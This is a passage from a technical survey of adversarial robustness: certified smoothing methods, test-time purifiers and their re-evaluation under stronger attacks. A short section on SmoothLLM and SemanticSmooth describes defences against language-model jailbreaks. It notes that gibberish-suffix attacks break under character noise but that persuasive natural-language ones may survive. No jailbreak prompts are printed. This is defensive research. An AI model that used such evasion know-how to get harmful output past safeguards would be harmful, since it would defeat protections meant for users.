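| 2.5 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Dual smoothing's certified accuracy was about six percentage points higher than the multi-scale method's at radii of 0.5 and 0.75 (relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0%), but its clean accuracy was six points lower. The ranking may depend on the classifier. Using a different one, Jeong and Shin reported 40.5% for their own method at radius 0.5 and 20.1% at radius 1.25, where dual smoothing reached 17.8%.

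A well-chosen fixed noise level did better than dual smoothing at radii up to 1.25. Dual smoothing did better from 1.75 upward, but only after fine-tuning, which the fixed-noise classifier did not receive. When both methods used the same classifier, the best fixed level did better at every radius in the table.

Jeong and Shin object to this kind of comparison because no single classifier achieves all the figures in the fixed-noise column. Their objection matters to a developer who wants both high clean accuracy and some large certificates. With the same classifier, dual smoothing had 20 points more clean accuracy than fixed noise of 1.0 and still certified some images at a radius of 2.5. But a developer who cares about only one radius can choose the fixed noise level that suits it.

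On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues let the system choose between 0.5 and 1.0.

| ℓ2 radius | Fixed 0.5 | Fixed 1.0 | Dual smoothing, same classifier | Multi-scale, fine-tuned | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
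| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The objection is weaker here. One classifier with fixed noise of 0.5 certified more images than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, with 64.4% against 60.6% at a radius of 0.5, even though only the dual system had a fine-tuned classifier. Dual smoothing did better than the fixed-noise classifier only at a radius of 2, where it certified 17.0% of images and the multi-scale method certified 25.2%.

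Much of the loss probably comes from having to certify the choice of noise level. At radius 1.5 on ImageNet, dual smoothing with the same classifier certified fewer images than either fixed level. On CIFAR-10, a version that chose between noise levels of 0.25 and 0.5 certified 48.4% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% for a fixed level of 0.25 and 49.5% for a fixed level of 0.5. Choosing between the two levels at random would have done better if the choice didn't have to be certified.

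Adding noise levels can also make it harder to choose between them. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell to 41.3% with three levels and to 35.0% with a fourth level of 0.75. With more levels, the network has more boundaries between them and more images lie close to one, although finer adaptation should help in principle.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for fixed noise. The multi-scale method averaged 20.2 seconds but needed 42.2 when it had to try all three levels. Training took about 20 processor-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it took roughly 5,900, mostly to compute the training images' radii at each noise level.

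The proof also allows a different classifier at each noise level. Sun and colleagues used this to combine a classifier that was good at small radii with one that was good at large radii, and replacing these with better classifiers improved the whole system. The choosing network could also send queries to a Lipschitz-bounded network, in which case the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified distances.

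### Looking at the image twice

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model's input to each query instead of choosing from a list of noise levels. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory originally developed to publish statistics without revealing any individual's data. It measures how hard it is to tell from noisy outputs which of two similar inputs produced them. If an attacker's change hardly affects the distribution of the noisy outputs, it cannot greatly affect the votes either.

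Each noisy look at the query uses up part of a budget. A look with noise σᵢ costs 1/σᵢ², and the looks together have the same certificate as a single look with noise σ if

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two looks with noise of 0.71 each therefore use as much of the budget as one look with noise of 0.5. The system can use the result of the first look to decide what to do in the second without using any more of the budget. This is safe because the decision depends only on a noisy copy of the query, so the budget already accounts for any influence an attacker could have on it.

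Lyu and colleagues use this against ℓ∞ attacks. A network takes the first noisy copy and produces a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the query by the mask, adds noise to make a second copy, and classifies the average of the two copies. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε can change the masked image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε times the ℓ2 norm of the mask. The second copy therefore needs less noise when the mask removes more of the image.

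Suppose the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and sets the rest to zero. Its ℓ2 norm is then half that of a mask that keeps every pixel, so the noise in the second look falls from 0.71 to 0.35. Averaging the two looks gives noise of 0.32 on the remaining pixels, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with the same certificate. Masking doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the whole change into the pixels that the mask keeps.

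The method works best when much of the image is irrelevant. Lyu and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs and tested 200 images at each size. The table gives clean accuracy at σ = 0.5.

| Image width in pixels | Fixed noise | Fixed mask | Nearest-neighbour noise | Adaptive mask |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 (no background) | 63.6% | 64.8% | 59.1% | 64.0% |
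| 48 | 64.3% | 64.1% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| 64 | 63.0% | 62.5% | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| 96 | 56.6% | 59.5% | 10.8% | 69.8% |

The nearest-neighbour column shows results for the method of Súkeník and colleagues. Its accuracy fell sharply as the backgrounds grew. An irrelevant background changes an image's distance to the training images without making the object easier to recognise.

One task was to decide whether the mouth was slightly open in a photograph of a face. At σ = 0.5, adaptive masking raised clean accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3%. That radius is about one step on the 256-step colour scale. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at 0.005 with σ = 1.0. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds with adaptive masking, compared with 12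 for fixed noise.

### Adapting over many denoising steps

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the budget idea to ℓ2 attacks. Its system starts from pure noise and builds up an image with a diffusion model. At each step, it mixes some of the query into the model's current prediction and then adds noise. How much of the budget a step uses depends on how much of the query it mixes in and how much noise it adds, and the amount of noise can depend on earlier steps. The system keeps a running total and stops using the query once the total reaches the budget. The model can then finish the image without affecting the certificate, because it no longer uses the query.

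On 250 ImageNet images with σ = 1.0, the best version of the adaptive method had a certified accuracy of 61.2% at radius 0, slightly below the 62.0% of ordinary one-step denoising. It scored 46.8% against 38.4% with σ = 1.5, and 32.0% against 26.8% with σ = 2.0. But DensePure, an earlier method that denoises in many steps without this kind of adaptation, scored 45.6% and 31.2% at those two levels. These scores are only three images and two images lower, so most of the gain over one-step denoising may not come from adapting to the query.

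The starting budget also differs between the published pseudocode, which uses 1/σ, and the proof, which needs 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.5 the pseudocode's budget is 50% too large. This may only be a misprint. But if the experiments also started at 1/σ, the system added less noise than the certificates require at the noise levels where it did best.

### The dispute over noise fixed at the clean image

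The largest reported gains come from Hong and colleagues, whose October 2025 paper gives each colour value its own noise level. On CIFAR-10 they report certified accuracy of 65% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method they list. Their certificate assumes that the system keeps the noise it chose for the clean image, but their prediction procedure generates noise from whatever input it receives.

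In their view, earlier methods had to store noise settings to keep their certificates valid, whereas theirs only has to fix the noise after seeing the clean image. They argue that the noise may depend on the clean input because a certificate always concerns one particular clean input. Lyu and colleagues had already rejected this argument for UniCR, an earlier method whose development Hong also led. They accepted UniCR's training-time adaptation but judged its test-time adaptation unsound, and left the test-time version out of their comparison.

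The dispute is over whether the fixed-noise classifier that Hong and colleagues certify is the one an attacker would face. Their method can add an offset to the image as well as noise, and the offset does not reduce the certified radius. In an extreme case, an ordinary, fragile network classifies a clean photograph as a cat, and the system then adds the offset that turns the photograph into a standard picture of a cat. The base classifier recognises the standard picture under heavy noise, so the theorem certifies a large radius. But a tiny change to the photograph could make the fragile network classify it as a dog, and the deployed system would then add the offset for a standard dog.

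Hong and colleagues did not build this system, but observe that their trained network produces large offsets to compensate for high noise. Their two simpler versions, which use the same noise pattern for every image and have an undisputed guarantee, improved the certified radius only slightly, and one did worse than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the disputed version. A direct test would be to attack the full prediction procedure inside the certified radius, regenerating the noise settings for each altered image.

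## Adapting the input or the model at each query

Purification alters the query before classification to remove any change an attacker has made. Model adaptation leaves the query as it is and adjusts the network's weights or internal values. Many per-query defences have no certificate, so they have to be judged by how well they perform under attack. Defences of both kinds have often scored much lower in later tests than first reported.

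### How much smoothing each image needs

Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, used ordinary image filters as a defence. They took 39,156 ImageNet photographs that a standard network classified correctly, altered them with a PGD attack and then smoothed the results. One of their best filters was anisotropic diffusion, which repeatedly moves each pixel's value towards its neighbours' values. A difference D between two neighbours has an effect proportional to

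D · exp(−(D/K)²),

where K is a constant. With K = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 has almost its full effect and a difference of 0.3 has almost none. The filter therefore removes faint speckle but keeps the edges of objects.

Accuracy rose with the first few passes of the filter, then fell as further passes erased useful detail. The number of passes needed differed between images. With the same number for every image, accuracy was 72.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and 55.5% at 0.05. When Tang and colleagues instead tried up to 30 passes on each image and counted it as correct if any number of passes gave the right label, accuracy rose to 83.6% and 70.1%.

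A real defender cannot choose the number of passes this way, because doing so requires knowing the right label. The count also includes lucky guesses. On a ten-class problem, random guessing would be right at least once in 30 tries for 96% of images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the figure would be 3%, so random guessing explains little of the gain here.

Tang and colleagues reached 100% by choosing the test images. For each filter, they selected more than 20,000 images on which it worked. On the set chosen for anisotropic diffusion, that filter scored 100%, while a bilateral filter, which also preserves edges, scored 88.5%. They used this result to warn that even a large test set can be biased towards one defence.

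Even the scores without hindsight are probably too high, because the attack targeted the network without the smoothing. As the attack ran for more steps, accuracy after smoothing fell and then rose, whereas an attack designed for the whole system should not become weaker with more steps.

### A purifier, step by step

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, describe a more elaborate purifier that Yoon and co-workers introduced in 2021. It uses a score network, which estimates the direction in which a noisy image should move to look more natural. The system handles a query as follows:

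1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.
2. Move the noisy image in the direction the score network gives, ten times in a row, with a step length that depends on the image.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 ten times with fresh noise, average the class probabilities and return the class with the highest average.

One prediction takes ten passes through the classifier and 200 through the score network. Steps 2 and 3 use only the noisy copy, so the procedure has the same form as randomized smoothing with a denoiser in front of the classifier, and counting votes would in principle give a valid certificate. But even ten unanimous votes would certify an ℓ2 radius of less than 0.001 at the usual 0.1% error rate, so the evidence for this purifier's robustness comes from tests instead.

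### Model adaptation, step by step

Chen and co-workers (2021) designed a defence that corrects a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They assumed that an attacker's change does more damage to these numbers as it moves through the layers. Their method works like this:

1. Before deployment, run clean images through the network and find the main directions in which each layer's activations vary.
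2. When a query arrives, measure how much of each layer's activations those directions fail to reproduce.
3. Add an offset to each layer's output, and use gradient descent to adjust the offsets until the total error is smaller.
4. Run the network once more with the final offsets and return its answer.

The model's weights stay fixed, but each query gets its own offsets. Chen and co-workers reported 50% accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Croce and colleagues reimplemented the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy under an attack that was not adapted to the defence.

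An attacker who knows about the defence can make the network give a wrong answer with non-zero offsets, although Chen and co-workers had argued that the attacker would need to drive the offsets towards zero. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that took the offsets into account, accuracy fell to 5.6%.

### Nine defences tested again

These were two of nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested on CIFAR-10. The table compares each defence with the fixed model it was built on. The budget is 8/255 in every row except the second. The "reported" figure in that row is the 34.5% from the rebuilt version. The first two defences adapt the model, and the other seven purify the query.

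| What the defence does | Slowdown | Reported | Retested | Fixed model alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes features through a stabilising layer | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects activations (budget 2/255) | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Raises the loss for all classes together | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raises confidence in the first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Makes the outputs for two altered views agree | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
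| Takes one step towards what a detector rates as clean | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Takes ten steps towards what a detector rates as clean | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores image structure learned by comparing images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise and denoises | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every reported score was too high. Five of the defences used a fixed model that was already robust. None of them improved its robustness, and four reduced it by between 1.0 and 5.5 points. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points is weak evidence of harm.

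Yoon and co-workers' denoiser raised an undefended model's score from 0% to 33.7% against the attacks tried. That is a large improvement, but all five robust fixed models in the table scored higher without extra computation at prediction time.

The defence that changes the image to make the classifier more confident in its first label cannot improve robustness, because that label stays the same apart from rare numerical errors. The higher confidence flattens the loss, which makes it harder for many attacks to find a useful direction. An attack that used only the final labels reduced the accuracy of both the defended and undefended models to 66.6%. An attack computed on the undefended model and then applied to the defended one reduced both to 63.7%.

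### Why tests give scores that are too high

Gradient attacks need to know how a small change to the query affects the final answer. A purifier that works by optimisation makes this hard to calculate. It repeatedly replaces the image z with z − η∇G(z), where G is a score to be lowered and η is the step size. A small change in z affects the next image by a factor of

I − η∇²G,

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²G describes how the slope of G changes from place to place. If the testing software treats the slope as a constant, it drops the second term. In one dimension with η∇²G = 1.9, the true factor is −0.9, so raising the query lowers the purified value. The faulty calculation gives a factor of 1, and the attack then moves in exactly the wrong direction.

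*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) found this error in the tests of CLIPure, which purifies queries using CLIP, a model trained on images with text. The reported accuracies of CLIPure's two versions under AutoAttack, 91.1% and 88.0%, both fell to 0.0% when the calculation was corrected.

Another common shortcut is to run the full purifier to get an answer but compute the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works fairly well for simple filters and JPEG compression, which preserve most of the image's structure. Diffusion purifiers make larger structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient is often misleading.

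Software defaults can also inflate an adaptive model's score. AutoAttack normally returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example, so a tester who attacks a robust fixed model and reuses the results on its adaptive version is testing many unaltered images. For the stabilising layer in the table, this mistake gave a score of 60.9%, seven points above the fixed model. When Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest change found for every image, even when the attack had failed, the score was 52.2%.

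Randomness can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked one purifier three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, the measured accuracies were 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. Averaging 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55.0–58.3%.

A test can also make a random defence look weaker than it is. If the tester counts the first wrong answer as a successful attack, some of those answers will be due to chance. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that its attack reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 46.9%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and checked each resulting image with 50 fresh purifications, accuracy was 61.6%.

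A careful test takes a lot of computation. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps on CIFAR-10 and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, so a single image needed 2,000 complete purifications, each with its own gradient calculation. Researchers are therefore likely to test slow defences with weaker attacks, although a determined attacker may be willing to run stronger ones.

### Diffusion purifiers under full-gradient attacks

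DiffPure, which Nie and co-workers introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the query and then removes it over many steps with a diffusion model. In the experiments in *DiffAttack*, more noise steadily lowered clean accuracy because the model reconstructed the image less faithfully, while a moderate amount gave the best accuracy under attack.

Computing the exact gradient through all these steps normally takes too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) argues that earlier tests of DiffPure were insufficient and uses gradient checkpointing to obtain the full gradient. Du and colleagues also use checkpointing, storing the image after each step and then recalculating one step at a time while working backwards. This about doubles the computing time, but memory use stays roughly constant as the number of steps grows.

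The next table shows how much this matters on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small, partly random steps towards images that a trained network scores as more likely. TARO is Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Approximate gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Earlier type of diffusion model | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
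| Energy-based purifier | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| TARO | 90.6% | 88.3% | 71.1% |
| TARO with a learned attack model | 91.0% | 86.9% | 87.5% |

The first three rows come from Du and colleagues, who used 510 images. DiffPure's original evaluation reported 70.6%, using a better approximation of the gradient than the one in the table's third column. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure had 77% clean accuracy and 22% under the full-gradient attack, down from the 40.9% originally reported.

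DiffPure's remaining robustness seems to come largely from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers in a setting where the attacker did not have to deal with their randomness. It concluded that purifiers cannot properly remove an attacker's change, and that random noise mainly makes it harder to find an effective direction for the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken or redirect the attacker's change.

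The protection still has some value, since a real attacker usually cannot predict the noise. But in that case purification works more like smoothing than like repairing the input, and an attacker who averages over enough noise can recover much of the direction useful for the attack.

### Newer purifiers and a different attack

TARO works by optimisation. In each round, it adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the current image and denoises both. The result from the small noise, F, keeps more detail. The result from the large noise, C, is less sensitive to the attacker's change but may lose the object. TARO then moves the image towards

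C + γ(F − C).

With γ = 1.4, one of the main settings, the target is 1.4F − 0.4C, which exaggerates the details that F has and C lacks. The system repeats this for 20 rounds before classifying the input. One variant adds a second network that has learned what attackers' changes usually look like.

Plain TARO's accuracy was about 17 points lower under the full-gradient attack than under the approximate one. The variant's accuracy barely changed, and at 87.5% it was 3.5 points below its clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best adversarially trained network reached 73.7%, so 87.5% would be a large improvement.

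The 87.5% result needs more testing. Wesego and Rooshenas used only 128 images for the full-gradient attack, so sampling error alone could shift the figure by about six points either way. The attack may also have been weak, because Score-Opt-O, an earlier purifier, scored 65.0% under the approximate attack but 74.2% under the supposedly stronger full-gradient attack. The set-ups may have differed, but a stronger attack should not raise accuracy by nine points. Since CLIPure fell from 91.1% to zero, a high score against one implementation of an attack is not convincing by itself.

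Attackers can also change an image in ways that a norm budget does not describe. DiffBreak, by Kassis et al. (2025), makes broad, smooth changes and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them hard to notice. Wesego and Rooshenas found that it reduced the accuracy of both one-step denoising and a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while the TARO variant kept 90.1%. They tested only 64 images in each of three trials, and these scores are not comparable with those at 8/255 because DiffBreak allows different changes.

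### Compression as a purifier

Compressing an image and reconstructing it can remove an attacker's change along with other small details. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested several compression methods on ImageNet. One of them, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. A high setting fills in plausible textures where compression has removed the originals, while a low one leaves more visible signs of compression.

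The realistic version had 62.0% clean accuracy and the less realistic one 46.1%. The table shows their accuracy as the attack ran for more steps.

| Attack steps | Less realistic, 4/255 | Realistic, 4/255 | Less realistic, 8/255 | Realistic, 8/255 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

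Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes compression harder to attack. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the advantage, because at 4/255 the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 attack steps, while the other version kept 17%. Both are still weak defences. A ten-step attack would have made the realistic version look almost twice as robust as it was.

The attack at first barely lowered the accuracy of another compression method, Hyperprior, because the method's gradient gave it no useful information. Accuracy was 78.9% after 400 steps, compared with 79.2% on clean images, and replacing the gradient with random numbers gave nearly the same score. When Räber and colleagues instead took gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

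Compression with CRDR is fast, taking 1.5 seconds for 100 images, while one diffusion purifier needed more than an hour. However, adding CRDR lowered the accuracy of all 11 leading models tested from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The defences that Croce and colleagues tested also did more harm than good when placed before a robust classifier.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

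Bai and colleagues keep the robust classifier and combine its answer with that of an ordinary, more accurate one. If g and h are the class probabilities from the ordinary and robust classifiers, the mixed probabilities are

(1 − α) · g + α · h.

The weight α can be the same for every query, or a third network can choose it for each one. The mixture is useful because the robust classifier tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In one experiment, the average gap between its two highest probabilities was 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images that it misclassified. The ordinary classifier's average gap was 0.98 on clean images that it classified correctly and almost 1.00 on attacked images that it misclassified.

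With α = 0.6, on a clean image that only the ordinary classifier gets right, its average weighted gap is 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.39, which exceeds the robust classifier's 0.6 × 0.43 = 0.26. On an attacked image that only the robust classifier gets right, its average weighted gap is 0.6 × 0.77 = 0.46, which exceeds the ordinary classifier's 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.40. At these averages, the mixture gives the right answer in both cases if the two classifiers are choosing between the same two classes.

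This also leads to a guarantee. In the worst case, the attacker makes the ordinary classifier give a probability of 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one. If the robust classifier's gap is at least m, the right class still wins as long as

α · m ≥ 1 − α, which means m ≥ (1 − α)/α.

For α = 0.8, the robust classifier needs a gap of at least 0.25 throughout the permitted neighbourhood. For α = 0.5 it needs a gap of 1, and below 0.5 no guarantee is possible without knowing more about the ordinary classifier.

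If the robust classifier's probabilities have a known Lipschitz constant L for every class, the certified radius is

(M − (1 − α)/α) / (2L),

where M is the gap at the query. With M = 0.9, L = 1 and α = 0.8, the radius is 0.325, compared with 0.45 for the robust classifier alone. Mixing therefore gives up some certified radius in return for better clean accuracy.

A network that sets α based on the query could break this guarantee, because an attacker can try to make it output a low value. Bai and colleagues point out that a fixed lower limit on α prevents this. If α can never fall below 0.8, a gap of 0.25 is enough for every value the network might output, so the guarantee holds however unstable that output is.

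Their strongest practical system has no such certificate, because its robust classifier is adversarially trained. Compared with the robust classifier alone, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.25% to 95.23% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.69% to 68.06%. On CIFAR-100, where robust classifiers lose more clean accuracy, the best mixture scored 85.21% on clean images and 38.72% under attack. Its clean accuracy was about ten points higher than its robust classifier's, and its accuracy under attack was about four points lower.

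The result depends heavily on how the developer trains the network that chooses α. Bai and colleagues compared three versions on CIFAR-100, using a different robust classifier.

| Attack used to train the choosing network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (robust classifier alone) | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| PGD without access to the choosing network's gradients | 84.0% | 23.5% |
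| PGD with full access | 84.0% | 26.4% |
| AutoAttack with full access | 80.9% | 32.9% |

The first two versions lost more than ten points of accuracy under an attack stronger than the one used in their training. The third lost much less, and an additional attack designed to lower α reduced its accuracy only to 32.8%. An unfamiliar attack might do more damage, though setting a minimum value for α would limit it.

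Bai and colleagues also proved that an ideal choice of α would make the mixture right whenever either classifier is right, provided the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images don't overlap. Their proof sets α to 0 when the ordinary classifier is right and to 1 otherwise, which requires knowing the right label. Tang and colleagues also needed the label to choose the best number of filter passes. A real system doesn't have that label, so the measured results are a better guide to what it can do.

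### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to language models. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate check classifies each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. The system then returns one of the answers that match the majority classification.

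This works best against jailbreaks that add a string of seemingly meaningless characters, because small changes often stop such strings from working. Robey and co-workers reported that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one well-known attack of this type to below 1% on several models. Their guarantee assumes that the attack fails once a certain number of its characters change, so it depends on the kind of attack, unlike a certified radius for an image.

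Taking a majority vote over altered copies of a prompt reduces an attack's success rate if it is low but increases it if it is high. If each of ten copies has a 20% chance of producing a jailbreak, at least six will do so only 0.6% of the time. If the chance is 70%, at least six will do so 85% of the time. An attack in ordinary language, such as a persuasive story, may survive a few spelling errors and so keep a high success rate.

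The same changes also damage harmless prompts. If the system alters each character with a probability of 10%, about 41% of five-letter words will contain at least one altered character. Robey and co-workers acknowledged a small loss of performance on ordinary prompts. Running ten copies also takes about ten times as much computation as running one. Altering fewer characters would preserve more of the meaning but stop fewer attacks.

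Ji and co-workers argued in 2024 that no existing defence protected against attacks written in ordinary language without sacrificing too much usefulness. Their method, SemanticSmooth, takes a vote over the model's responses to copies of the prompt with similar meanings, such as paraphrases and summaries, instead of copies with random spelling errors. They reported that it protected better against several kinds of jailbreak and that the model still performed well on ordinary instructions.

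## Certified radii, accuracy under attack and clean accuracy compared

For one model, one test set and one set of permitted changes,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose an adversarially trained network keeps 70% accuracy under an attack, and a smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 55% at the same radius. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 70%, while the smoothed classifier's is between 55% and its clean accuracy, so the smoothed classifier may well be more robust. The 15-point difference could reflect a real advantage for the adversarially trained network, a loose proof or a weak attack.

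One model is certain to be more robust than another only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. It therefore helps to report both figures for every model, as in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo.

Certified radii can greatly understate a network's robustness. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and their co-workers estimated the local Lipschitz constant of a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, at about 25 after training on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.25. Multiplying the layers' constants gave 3.19 × 10¹², so a certificate based on that product would be about 100 billion times smaller than one based on the estimate. Weak attacks can also mislead, by making a model look more robust than it is. CLIPure's accuracy fell from 91.1% to zero under a corrected attack.

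### Converting between norms

On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. Conversely, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change of up to r/√d, where d is the number of colour values. The table gives r/√d in units of 1/255.

| ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ steps covered, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ steps covered, ImageNet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
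| 1.0 | 4.60 | 0.66 |
| 1.74 | 8.0 | 1.14 |

A certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 therefore protects a CIFAR-10 image against the usual ℓ∞ attack. It must also protect against many other changes within that radius, such as turning a whole pixel from black to white.

An ℓ∞ attack that succeeds within 8/255 is also a successful ℓ2 attack within 1.74, so accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy at that ℓ2 radius. A failed ℓ∞ attack is little evidence of robustness to ℓ2 attacks, even at a radius of 0.5, because an ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by the full 0.5.

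The best adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept 73.7% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255. The dual system of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is large enough to cover that attack. The 65-point difference is a poor guide to how the two would compare under the same attack, because the certificate also has to cover every other change within that radius.

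*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a smoothed language model for detecting hostile network traffic. It compares the model's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of the same numerical value. The paper acknowledges that this is only a consistency check, because the ℓ2 certificate doesn't cover every perturbation the ℓ∞ attack allows.

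The two percentages also have different denominators. The attack figure counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, while the certified figure counts all inputs. If a model classifies 80 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 16 of those, the attack figure is 80%, but accuracy over all 100 inputs is 64%. With a certified accuracy of 60%, the reported gap would be 20 points instead of four. The paper reports a gap of up to 30 points and attributes it to using only 200 noisy copies. Some of the gap must come from the denominators, and some may come from the attack, which the testers computed on a different model and then transferred.

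### Certificates and attacks on the same model

Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Their attack takes 20 gradient steps, each based on an average over noisy copies of the image. With one copy per step, it was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier. It grew stronger up to 128 copies, after which more copies made no noticeable difference.

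At a radius of 0.5, Cohen's best model had a certified accuracy of 43%. Salman's best model had 57% (58% in a later version of the paper), which was higher than the accuracy of Cohen's models under attack. The true robust accuracy of Cohen's best model at that radius is therefore between 43% and 57%. Salman's best model is more robust at this radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error.

When the defender uses fewer copies, the system abstains more often, and each abstention counts as an error. Accuracy under attack measured with 100 copies can therefore fall below certified accuracy measured with 100,000, even if every certificate is valid.

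The gap can be much smaller than 14 points. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used GloRo's training method on an MNIST network with eight hidden layers. They certified 95.74% of its test predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, and several attacks left 97.46% unchanged, so only 1.72% were neither certified nor changed by an attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues, by contrast, found attacks at about eighty times the certified radius on a digit network with ordinary training. Training a network for its certificate can evidently make the certificate much tighter, though MNIST is an easy dataset and the radius was very small.

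Delattre and colleagues tried to narrow the gap for randomized smoothing in two ways. The first improves the vote count. The longer radius formula also uses the rival classes' vote shares, so it needs an upper bound on each of them as well as a lower bound on the leading class's share. The standard method divides the permitted error rate among all the classes. With 1,000 classes and a total error rate of 0.1%, each bound may fail only once in a million times, so it has to be very conservative.

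Their method first classifies 100 noisy copies and sorts the classes into three groups: the leader, the runner-up and everything else. If "everything else" gets more votes than the runner-up, the method splits that group further. It then classifies 10,000 fresh copies and bounds each group's share of the votes. An upper bound on a group's share also applies to every class in the group, so three to five bounds can usually replace 1,000 per-class bounds.

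Replacing 1,000 bounds with five increases the certified radius modestly. For example, if σ = 0.5, the leader gets 45% of 10,000 votes, and no rival group gets more than 20%, the radius increases from about 0.147 to 0.155.

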